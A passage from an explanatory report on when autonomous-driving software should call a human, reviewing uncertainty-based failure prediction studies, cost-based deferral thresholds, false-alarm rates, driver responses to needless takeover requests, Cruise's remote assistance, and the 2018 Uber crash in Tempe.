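| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 / 96 | 26 / 83 | 63 / 95 | 37 / 92 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 42 / 100 | 91 / 89 | 100 / 92 | 78 / 94 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 | 98 / 93 | 96 / 94 |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 57 | 60 / 79 |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 | 12 / 75 | 43 / 95 | 24 / 88 |

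(The figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.)

Dropout and ensembles flagged nearly the same share of failures, but dropout was less precise. Almost two in three of its warnings were false, and raising the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not help. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of 50 took 17.7, while 32 dropout passes took 13.6. These times are for DAVE-2, which is much smaller than the networks that drive real cars.

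The abstract states that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". That is true of some combinations, such as 50 networks in extreme weather or five networks when the driving network was defective. But with five networks in extreme weather, 58% of the warnings were false, at a threshold that normal driving should have exceeded in only one window in 1,000. Grewal and colleagues attribute such gaps to measuring precision in abnormal conditions, but elsewhere in the paper they write that they counted false alarms on normal runs, so the explanation is not entirely clear.

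Warnings became less reliable further ahead of the failure. The 50-network ensemble's average recall was 100% at one second, 99% at two and 84% at three, but only 70% at three seconds in milder weather. Dropout's average recall at three seconds was 83%. That is roughly in line with an earlier simulator study by Michelmore and colleagues, which, according to Kuhn, used dropout to predict 73% of crashes three seconds ahead.

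In the runs with defective networks, the scenes looked just like the training images. SelfOracle, which measures only how familiar an image is, flagged 57% of the failures on average and 41% at three seconds, while the five-network ensemble flagged 92% on average. So a check for unfamiliar scenes would not be enough by itself, because software can also fail in scenes that resemble its training data.

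Several features of the test probably make the results look better than they would on a road. The researchers induced every failure, either with weather that the network had never trained on or with a defect, and both contrast sharply with the sunny driving on which they set the threshold. The researchers also report each method at the threshold setting that gave it the best overall result on these same failures. The track had no traffic, so the car could not misjudge a pedestrian or another driver. The results show that ensemble disagreement can precede a loss of lane-keeping, but not that it precedes the wider range of situations that need a human.

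### Wrong forecasts in real traffic

A driving system must also predict where other road users will go. These predictions go wrong in ordinary traffic without anyone inducing the error, so they offer a more natural test. Shao and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on recordings of an intersection with traffic lights in China. The ensemble classified each road user's next manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping. The researchers then checked whether its wrong answers had higher uncertainty than its right ones.

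On other recordings from the same intersection, the AUC was 0.911 for total entropy and 0.864 for mutual information. The simplest score, which uses only the probability of the top answer, had the highest AUC, 0.918. Single networks reached about 0.87, so the ensemble helped, even though mutual information, which measures disagreement among its networks, did not do best.

The researchers then tried the same networks at two intersections abroad. The AUC for total entropy stayed at 0.914 at the one in Bulgaria but fell to 0.792 at the one in the United States. Forecasts were less accurate at both than at the original intersection in China, yet average total entropy was slightly lower in Bulgaria than in China (0.299 against 0.318). A threshold set in China would therefore probably have produced fewer calls in Bulgaria, despite the worse forecasts there.

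Mutual information did rise, from 0.068 in China to 0.100 in Bulgaria and 0.148 in the United States. It was better than total entropy at showing that the networks were in an unfamiliar place, but worse at identifying which individual forecasts were wrong. A developer may therefore want to track both, using mutual information to notice that a car has moved beyond its training data and total entropy to decide on individual cases.

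The usefulness of an uncertainty score also depended heavily on the forecasting model. For models that predict an exact path, Shao and colleagues discarded the most uncertain forecasts first and measured the error in the rest. On their scale, 0 means this worked no better than discarding forecasts at random, and 1 means it removed them in order of their true error. The model Trajectron++ scored between 0.68 and 0.91, while PGP, which led a major benchmark on almost every measure when it came out, scored only 0.24 to 0.30.

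Shao and colleagues suspect that PGP's design is responsible. PGP draws random samples and groups the resulting paths into clusters, so the spread of its final paths reflects these steps as well as its confidence. They conclude that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures but "should be used with caution". A team that switches to a more accurate forecasting model has to retest the trigger, because the new model's uncertainty may be less useful.

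A wrong forecast does not always mean the car needs human help. If the software predicts that a distant cyclist will turn and the cyclist rides straight on, the error may not affect the car's driving. Testing whether uncertainty identifies the cases where the car does need help requires recordings in which somebody had to intervene.

### Disengagements from BMW's test cars

Kuhn had such recordings from BMW development cars, which drove in a prototype autonomous mode for six months with a safety driver at the wheel. They drove on city roads and motorways around Munich, by day and night and in rain, snow and fog. Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and, for comparison, an equal number of random ten-second sequences from undisturbed driving. Kuhn trained the models on 80% of the sequences and used 255 of each kind for the final test.

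Kuhn trained one model on the car's motion (speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn), one on images from the front camera, and one on the paths the car planned for the next three seconds. A combined model averaged the failure probabilities from all three.

For comparison, Kuhn rebuilt two published methods that need no examples of failure. Both use networks that learn to reproduce the car's steering from camera images. The first, by Fridman and colleagues, measures how much the network's steering differs from the car's. The second trains an ensemble of five networks and uses the variance of their steering angles as the measure of uncertainty.

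| Method | Learned from failures? | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the car's steering and a separate network's | No | 0.578 | 56.6% |
| Variance among five steering networks | No | 0.635 | 63.1% |
| Car's motion | Yes | 0.852 | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | Yes | 0.872 | 79.6% |
| Camera images | Yes | 0.915 | 85.1% |
| Motion, paths and images combined | Yes | 0.956 | 89.1% |

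(The lower four rows come from a slightly different set of 2,624 disengagements. On the same test as the ensemble, the camera model had an AUC of 0.917.)

Accuracy is the share of sequences classified correctly. Half of the sequences end in a disengagement, so guessing would give 50%. When predicting seven seconds ahead, the ensemble was no more accurate than guessing, while the combined model flagged over 86% of the disengagements with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Seven seconds may or may not be enough warning for a distracted driver.

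Learning from failures clearly beat this form of uncertainty. But Kuhn treated the BMW software as a black box and did not measure the software's own uncertainty. The signal came from an ensemble of five networks that did not drive the car and had learned only to imitate its steering, so there was no particular reason to expect their variance to rise when the difficulty involved braking or right of way. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using a substitute network's uncertainty, but much weaker evidence against building uncertainty estimates into the driving software itself.

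The planned paths are closer to a signal from that software. Each new plan largely overlapped with the previous one in undisturbed driving, but the plans often kept changing before a disengagement. In one example, the car repeatedly planned a lane change to the left, with increasingly sharp turns, and then planned to stop, at which point the safety driver took over. The average curvature of the plans was about 25 degrees in undisturbed driving and more than 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement.

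A simple model that used only the curvature and length of a single plan reached an AUC of 0.719. It too was trained on recorded failures, so comparing it with the ensemble isn't fair. Still, the result suggests that developers could get a useful warning from how much a planner revises its plans, which they already log.

Such results can transfer poorly to other data. Fridman and colleagues first used their method to predict when drivers would take over from Tesla's Autopilot, and Kuhn reports that it was 90% accurate five seconds ahead. On the BMW data, the same method was 56.6% accurate. Several differences could explain the gap, since the Tesla data came from motorways, the BMW data included city streets, and Fridman and colleagues had a much larger training set.

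The good results for the models that learned from failures also need some discounting, because randomly chosen undisturbed driving is an easy comparison. Cars drove faster on average in the undisturbed sequences, and the motion model made most of its mistakes on slow undisturbed driving and fast failures. This suggests that it had partly learned to treat low speed as a sign of trouble. Heat maps of the camera models' decisions highlighted traffic lights, nearby cars and, in one case, a construction crane. A model that only recognised busy junctions would do well in this test, but on the road it would call a human at every one. Comparing each disengagement with undisturbed trips through the same or similar junctions would be a harder and more realistic test.

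Kuhn also pooled disengagements started by the car's safety system with those started by the safety driver. Only the driver-started disengagements can include hazards that the car missed, and the pooled accuracy doesn't show how well the models did on those disengagements.

### Takeovers by ordinary drivers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers ordinary Level 2 driving rather than test fleets. Its data set contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The carmaker's own assistance system was in control in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, was in control in the rest.

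One part of the study tested whether the traffic situation could be used to predict when the assistance system would disengage. It used 1,887 selected episodes in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 308 of them, the system disengaged within three seconds.

Wang and Zhou's main measure is looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 2 metres per second, looming is 0.1 per second. They also fitted a model of how drivers brake after they take over. This let them simulate one second of human driving from each moment in an episode and calculate how much looming it would have produced. If the assisted car produced more looming than the simulated driver, they called the difference excess looming. It is large when the system brakes later or more gently than a typical driver would.

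Drivers were more likely to take over when excess looming was high. Each increase of 0.01 per second raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, after accounting for speed and the other measures. But adding excess looming to the model improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.756 to 0.765. The next table shows the full model's performance at three thresholds.

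| Undisturbed episodes with a false alarm | Disengagements flagged | Flagged at least one second ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

These predictors describe distances and speeds, which an observer outside the car could measure. None of them measures the assistance system's uncertainty, so the study can't show whether the system was uncertain before a takeover, or whether an uncertainty trigger would have called the driver in time.

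It does provide a useful baseline. Traffic geometry alone predicts a fair share of takeovers, so a developer who finds that uncertainty rises before takeovers should check whether it improves the prediction once closing speed and distance are known. The uncertainty score may rise only because the car ahead is getting close, which simpler measurements already detect.

The false-alarm figures apply only to the selected episodes. Wang and Zhou point out that a rate per hour of driving would require continuous recordings, and the data consists of separate clips. They also can't identify the cause of every disengagement. Of the 308 disengagements, 209 began with the driver braking and 12 had no recorded driver input, so the system may have disengaged itself in a few cases.

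In the same study, Wang and Zhou reviewed video of 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 97 of them, the car was closing fast on a vehicle that was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. Wang and Zhou do not attribute this to a particular sensor or program. But if the software had not registered the vehicle at all, a trigger that relied on an uncertainty score for each detected object would have had no score for that vehicle. A trigger for such cases would have to use a score for the whole scene, such as disagreement between planned paths.

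In the recordings, danger also often continued to grow after a takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The predictions in the table came a median of 1.0 to 1.25 seconds before the disengagement, so many would have given the driver little extra time.

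### Which takeovers count as failures

Every test on takeovers treats the driver's decision as the right answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that human supervision is imperfect, so disengagement data includes needless takeovers and omits some necessary ones. In a test of an uncertainty trigger, a needless takeover makes a trigger that was correctly silent look as if it missed a hazard, and a hazard the driver overlooked makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

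Many takeovers are unrelated to a failure. When Wang and Zhou sorted their clips, about 60% showed a driver who was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign. They set these aside and kept 6,206 takeovers for their main analysis. The sorting was uncertain. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label, the two labels agreed in 79.4% of cases.

*DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software with recorded disengagements, automatically searches the movements of surrounding road users for something that would explain each disengagement. If it finds nothing, it classes the event as a "casual disengagement" and discards it. This removes some needless takeovers but could also discard real failures that involve no other road user, such as a misread lane marking.

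Companies already hold the data for a much better test. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes 11,162 usable takeover recordings from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, over four times as many as Kuhn had. Each covers the 30 seconds before and after the takeover and includes the sensor data and the driving model's output. The researchers used the recordings to retrain the model, not to test a trigger. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of the original logs and lane changes for 33.5%. A driver who takes over because the car is about to miss an exit is correcting a mistake that may not be dangerous, so these recordings would need sorting too.

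A company with such logs could compute its own software's uncertainty for the seconds before each takeover, and replay the event to see whether the car would have coped alone. It could then exclude the takeovers where the car would have coped, compare the rest with undisturbed driving in similar places, and check whether uncertainty predicts them better than closing speed and distance do. Outsiders cannot run this test from public records, so anyone judging a company's trigger should ask the company for the test results.

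## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A developer turns an uncertainty score into a trigger by choosing the value at which the system calls a human. The right value depends on the human as well as the software, because a call only helps if the human is enough less likely to err than the software to outweigh the drawbacks of calling. Situations that need a human are rare, so even a very good signal produces mostly false alarms. In experiments, drivers generally kept responding after needless alarms if they could see what had caused them, but few participants experienced more than a dozen such alarms.

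### When a call is worth making

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining. Under Chow's rule, as stated in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the classifier declines whenever the probability of its best answer is 1 − *c* or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier should answer only if that probability is above 80%. It would answer at either 88% or 96%, so the estimate has to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

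Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining. In a handover, the doubtful case goes to a person who may also get it wrong, so the decision depends on four quantities:

- *s* is the probability that the system would make an error in this situation if it continued alone.
- *h* is the probability of an error if the system calls the human, whether because the answer is wrong or because it comes too late.
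- *E* is the cost of an error, assumed to be the same whoever makes it.
- *C* is the cost of the handover itself, including the person's time and the delay to traffic.

Continuing alone has an expected cost of *sE*. Calling the human has an expected cost of *hE* + *C*. The system should therefore call when *sE* > *hE* + *C*, which rearranges to

*s* − *h* > *C* / *E*

The system should call a human when its chance of error exceeds the human's by more than the loss from a handover divided by the loss from an error. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same condition for one model that can pass cases to another. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) likewise suggests setting the loss from a deferral to the expert's weighted error plus a constant. If the human never errs, the condition reduces to Chow's rule.

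The next table shows how the threshold moves. The numbers are invented, and in most rows an error costs as much as 1,000 handovers.

| Situation | *h* | *C* / *E* | Call when *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reliable human | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Same human, but waiting makes each handover four times as costly | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Same human, but 5% of answers come too late to prevent an error | 6% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
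| Human who is often wrong | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Prompt, reliable human, with errors ten times as costly | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The effect of a slow human response depends on whether the car is moving. If a driverless taxi has stopped safely to wait for an answer, the delay raises only *C*, and the threshold barely changes. If a Level 3 car is approaching an obstacle at speed, a late response is an error, so the delay raises *h*, and the threshold rises by the same amount.

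The last row shows that even when errors are very harmful, the system shouldn't call a person at the slightest doubt. A higher *E* only shrinks *C* / *E*, and the threshold can't fall below *h*. Calling a person who is more likely than the software to cause a crash makes things worse, however severe the crash.

The human's error rate also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, so that the system compares its own chance of being right with the expert's current one. With a single fixed threshold, the system would hand over too often to a tired driver and too rarely to an alert one. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues describe DeepTake, a system that could help estimate the driver's current reliability. It uses data about the driver's body, the vehicle and the driver's other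 activities to predict whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, how quickly and how well. Pakdamanian and colleagues say earlier models that predicted takeover time or quality were only 61% to 79% accurate, too low for practical use.

The software's side of the comparison is no easier to estimate. The rule needs *s* as a probability, but many uncertainty scores, such as the variance among several networks' steering angles, are not probabilities. A developer can convert such a score into a probability by checking how often the car failed at each score level in test drives. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities are significantly wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds also make sense when one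 error is more serious than another, such as missing a pedestrian compared with missing a plastic bag.

### One million road segments

Suppose a fleet drives one million short road segments, and 100 of them need a human. The uncertainty signal catches 95% of those and wrongly fires on 1% of the rest. This gives

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 hits and 5 misses
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 10,094 calls, or 0.9%, are needed. The signal is accurate by most standards, but segments that don't need a human outnumber those that do by almost 10,000 to one. The same imbalance makes many published results look less impressive. Kuhn's best model for predicting disengagements of BMW's test cars flagged about 86% of them, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. At those rates, it would produce about 86 correct calls and nearly 150,000 false alarms here.

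Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000. If the signal still caught 95 hazards, 8.7% of the calls would be for real hazards. That requires a better signal, because raising the threshold on the existing one will also miss more hazards.

How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. The lower two rows of the next table assume the scores for the two kinds of segment follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the original 95% and 1%. The last column assumes the human gets 1% of all calls wrong, including needless ones, and adds those errors to the misses.

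| Signal and threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Calls that are needed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 106 |
| Better signal, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 16 |
| Original signal, threshold raised to give 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 30 |
| Original signal, threshold raised until half the calls are needed | 54 | 46 | 55 | 50% | 47 |

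Without any trigger, the fleet would make 100 errors. With the original threshold it makes 106, because the human gets about 101 of the 10,094 calls wrong. Raising the threshold lets 14 more hazards through but prevents about 90 human errors. Raising it further, until half the calls are needed, increases the total.

The result depends on the assumption that a wrong answer to a needless call leads to an error the car would not have made alone. That may be what happened in Austin, where a remote assistant told a stopped taxi that the school bus ahead did not have active signals. If people were never wrong, the original threshold would be worthwhile whenever an error was more than about 106 times as bad as a handover, which any serious crash surely is. So a threshold can be right even if few of the calls it triggers are needed. To judge it, the developer also has to know how often people give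 harmful answers to needless calls.

There is little real data to base these figures on, because companies do not publish how many situations need a human. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) describes a partly comparable road test of collision warnings. In the test, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with the system on and received about one warning per 100 miles, with false warnings at a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles. The share of false warnings was much lower than in the example, but the system warned of a narrow set of conflicts, while a driverless car has to recognise anything it can't handle.

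### Cruise's remote assistance

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, accepted frequent calls for help and tried to make each one quick to handle. After a press report in November 2023 on how often staff helped its cars, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote online that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban areas, according to Gizmodo. A company spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles.

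Vogt argued that reducing the figure much further would save little money, and that human review was useful in some situations. In the rule's terms, he considered *C* small. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each session occupied one assistant, assistants would have been busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% of the time (20 cars at 4%).

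Averages like these don't show surges, such as the one in December 2025 when a blackout in San Francisco led many Waymo cars to request help at once. The safety researcher Koopman notes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the more readily cars ask for help, the more staff a company may need for a surge. Frequent requests also make the company's efficiency figures look worse, which gives it a reason to set the threshold for asking too high.

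Cruise's cars often requested help before they were certain to need it. In a comment reproduced by Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, Vogt wrote that many requests "are resolved by the AV itself before the human even looks at things". In many other sessions, the car asked a human to confirm that it could proceed, which took seconds. Vogt gave no percentage for either group, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these disclosures.

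Asking early is a sensible way to make false alarms less disruptive. The car can withdraw a request if the situation resolves itself, and the person has more time if it doesn't. But early requests help only if the car recognises the problem and waits for an answer. Koopman notes that the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 did not wait for remote help first.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took its driverless cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved Cruise's technical work into driver assistance for private cars. The figures therefore cover one fleet in 2023 and may not resemble those of current services.

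### How drivers respond to needless requests

Every false alarm takes someone's attention and may also change how that person responds to the next call. Psychologists call a decline in response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is strong, a low threshold raises *h* and makes the necessary calls less effective.

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) compared the effects of false takeover requests and missed obstacles. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 sat through six automated drives in a simulator, each about 18 minutes long with 15 events. The system handled 93%, 80% or 60% of the events correctly, and its errors in any one drive were either all false requests or all missed obstacles. After a false request, drivers responded to the next real one 0.14 seconds faster on average, a difference that could be chance.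 After a missed obstacle, they responded 0.41 seconds slower. At lower reliability, drivers also trusted the system more when it made false requests than when it missed obstacles.

The results showed no sign of a cry-wolf effect on response time. But events occurred about once a minute, and the participants had learned about both kinds of error beforehand. A driver who gets one request a week, nearly always a false alarm, might behave differently.

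A false request doesn't seem very dangerous in itself. In TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), a test-track study with 36 people, drivers took over successfully after a false alarm, even when they had been busy with a tablet. When the car gave no warning of a real problem, 58% to 89% of the tablet users' takeovers failed, depending on the situation.

Whether drivers can see a reason for the alarm appears to matter a great deal. Lees and Lee distinguished alarms that seemed random from alarms with a visible but harmless cause, such as a parking car that stayed out of the way. Both count as false alarms here. In their simulator, 64 people in four groups drove the car themselves. Three groups had a collision warning system, and in two of these, only 5 of the 17 alarms signalled a real hazard.

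Drivers who had received random alarms rated their trust at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those with a perfectly accurate system and 3.8 for those whose needless alarms had a visible cause. When a real hazard followed, the random-alarm group slowed less and swerved more. The group whose needless alarms had a visible cause braked most often. The type of system made no significant difference for one very sudden hazard at the end.

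*Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016) found a similar pattern among 80 drivers, again in manual driving. Some received 12 correct warnings and 8 needless ones, and the researchers counted how often drivers came within one second of a collision.

| Warnings with a picture and a tone | Near-collisions |
|---|---|
| All correct | 12% |
| 40% needless, no visible reason | 19% |
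| 40% needless, visible reason | 1% |
| No warning system | 78% |

Drivers who received unexplained false alarms did worse than those with a perfect warning system but far better than those with no warning system. When the warning was a picture without a tone, false alarms had no significant effect on braking or near-collisions. Naujoks and colleagues therefore recommend less urgent warnings. Each warning group had only ten drivers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

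Explanations may help with takeover requests too. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* found that when drivers had to ask an on-board assistant for information, they complied with fewer requests if that information was 67% accurate than if it was fully accurate. The study found no such drop when the assistant explained what was happening and why without being asked. With an uncertainty trigger, drivers may see no reason for a request, because the trigger may fire over a disagreement inside the software that corresponds to nothing visible on the road. Showing them the object or planned path that caused the disagreement would probably make the request easier to accept.

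In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a simulated car asked drivers to put down a game and watch the road before each of five pedestrian crossings. This is a milder request than asking them to take over, which the car did only at the two crossings where pedestrians appeared. All 37 drivers in the analysis looked up every time. But after two requests with no takeover, only three of six drivers had their hands ready at the third crossing, and none of four had a foot ready. After two requests that led to takeovers, three of three had their hands ready and four of four had a foot ready. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that people may keep looking up while preparing less to act.

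Findings differ on whether false alarms or misses damage trust more. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier research often found false alarms to be worse, but that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks in which people could not easily see the system's mistakes. In simulated cars, Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) found that misses did more harm, and Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, found lower trust in situations involving possible misses. This is probably because people easily notice when a car misses an obstacle in front of it. A remote assistant who sees only the situations a car flags would not notice its misses, so the earlier finding that false alarms are worse may apply better to that job.

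### Whether needless calls keep people practised

A person whom the system almost never calls gets little practice and has little reason to stay alert. By this argument, a threshold that produces some needless calls is better than one that produces almost none.

The strongest support is Lees and Lee's finding that needless alarms made drivers respond more to real hazards when drivers could understand why the alarms had sounded. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports a test in a real car. The German inspection company and TU Dresden drove 49 people around a test track in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a safety driver secretly steered it with a joystick. After an unfounded takeover request, participants watched the road and controls about 44% of the time, up from 35%. A request with a stated reason had a similar effect, and the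 unfounded request did not reduce trust significantly more than the explained one.

A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning. Despite the extra attention, nobody took over both safely and in time. Six people recovered the car late, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. All participants had received one of the two kinds of request, so the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without one.

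The effect may also fade. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers' trust dropped after an automation failure but later recovered fully. Pakdamanian and colleagues point out that frequent alarms can startle and stress drivers. Scheduled exercises would provide practice more predictably than a low threshold, and the developer could hold them when a wrong response would do no harm.

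### Counting false alarms on the road

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which alarms were false. On the road, once a human has responded to an alarm, nobody sees whether the car would have coped alone.

Cruise's withdrawn requests are a partial exception. When a car resolved the situation before anyone looked, there is a record of what it did, and if that was safe, the call was a false alarm. But these cases were probably easier than the calls people answered, so we can't treat them as representative.

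A developer can recover some of the missing information by logging the software's top-ranked action before the human assistant replies. If the car proposes to proceed and the assistant agrees, the call was probably unnecessary, provided proceeding was safe and the car would eventually have done so without help. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a hurried assistant may approve a bad proposal.

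A more thorough check is to replay the call in simulation without the human's answer, as Google did with its safety drivers' takeovers. Simulating a request for help also requires modelling what the car does when no answer comes, such as waiting, trying another route or pulling over. The longer the simulation runs, the more its result depends on assumptions about other road users, so it is most reliable for the first few seconds.

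Checking every replay by hand would be slow, so a developer can let a random sample of calls proceed in simulation. The sample should be random because engineers who pick the interesting cases will overestimate how many calls were needed. It also has to be large. If 5 calls in a sample of 500 were needed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.3% to 2.3%. In the example of one million segments, that range is roughly 30 to 230 needed calls.

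The same method is almost useless for counting misses. With the original threshold, the system missed five hazards in the roughly 990,000 segments where it made no call, so a developer replaying those segments at random would have to check about 198,000 to find each miss.

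## Finding the hazards the system did not flag

When the system misses a hazard, it does not call a human, so developers cannot find the miss in the log of calls. In the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, the software repeatedly changed its label for a pedestrian in the seconds before impact, but no rule treated those changes as a warning. In 2026, Waymo's taxis entered closed freeway lanes more than 20 times, and it is unclear whether any of them called a human. Developers can find some misses by comparing their logs with outside records, but they need to review a random sample of uneventful driving to put an upper limit on how many remain.

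### Wrong without calling for help

A neural network can be confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to divide a probability of 1 among them, even if none fits. If a strange object shares a few strong features with the objects under one label, that label may receive 98%, which leaves the entropy low. An ensemble catches some of these errors, but networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake.

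Software can also identify every object correctly and still have no category for what is happening. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a traffic break, in which a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. The software may label the police car, the lights and the lanes with high confidence. If it has no category for a traffic break, it may treat the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. The uncertainty score for each object would stay low, so a handover trigger would need to measure whether the police car's movement fits any behaviour the software models.

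In other cases the software produces a warning, but a filter holds it back. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a hazard in 1% of camera frames. If errors in different frames are independent, requiring three reports in a row cuts the rate to one in a million. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so the gain is smaller. The filter also delays every real warning, and if the detector reports a real hazard only intermittently, each gap restarts the count and the alarm may never sound. These misses are the easiest to find afterwards if the developer logs warnings before the filter removes them.

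### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV with a safety driver, was travelling at 45 miles per hour. The NTSB reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
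|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software first detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | It changes the label to "other", meaning an unknown object. |
| 4.2 | It changes the label back to vehicle. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternates several times between vehicle and other. |
| 2.6 | The label becomes bicycle. |
| 1.5 | The label becomes unknown. The object is now partly in the SUV's lane, and the software plans to steer around it. |
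| 1.2 | The label returns to bicycle, now on a collision course. The steering plan no longer works, and a one-second delay begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alert sounds and the SUV begins a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer left. |

*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time it changed Herzberg's label, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever the label.

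Uber's software also had no category for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It never recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately and called it "action suppression". The software had been falsely detecting emergencies, so Uber made it wait while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow gently. The NTSB concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous.

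At the impact speed of 39 miles per hour, the SUV covered about 3.5 metres in the 0.2 seconds after the alert, less than its own length. An alert that late should count as a miss. But even without the delay, the safety driver probably could not have prevented the crash. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about one second before impact, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have gained very little time. Far more time, 4.4 seconds, passed between the first detection and the software's recognition of a collision course.

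### Whether the changing labels were a usable signal

Uber could have built a trigger from the label changes, because the software produced them during the drive. In Tempe, a rule that fires when an object on the roadway changes label for the third time would have fired between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Even at 2.7 seconds, the SUV was about 50 metres away. Steady braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about that distance, and California's new reporting rules count braking as hard only above 5 metres per second squared.

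The signal therefore came early enough for the car to act on, but it is less clear whether a human could have used it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but this driver was looking at a phone.

The crash data cannot show how often this rule would have fired for harmless objects, and distant or half-hidden objects may change labels often. It is also easy to design a rule that fits one crash after reading its timeline. To find out, Uber would have had to run the rule over its logs of uneventful trips and count the alarms. If there were too many to send to a human, the car could still have slowed a little for each one, because a needless slowdown is less disruptive than a needless handover.

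During automated driving, Uber also switched off a second detector, the Volvo's built-in forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, and Uber restored it after the crash. A developer who does not want a second system to control the car can still run it in the background and have engineers review every moment when it would have braked and the main software would not.

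### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The software in Tempe kept changing its interpretation, but on October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco settled on a wrong one and acted on it. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked, struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

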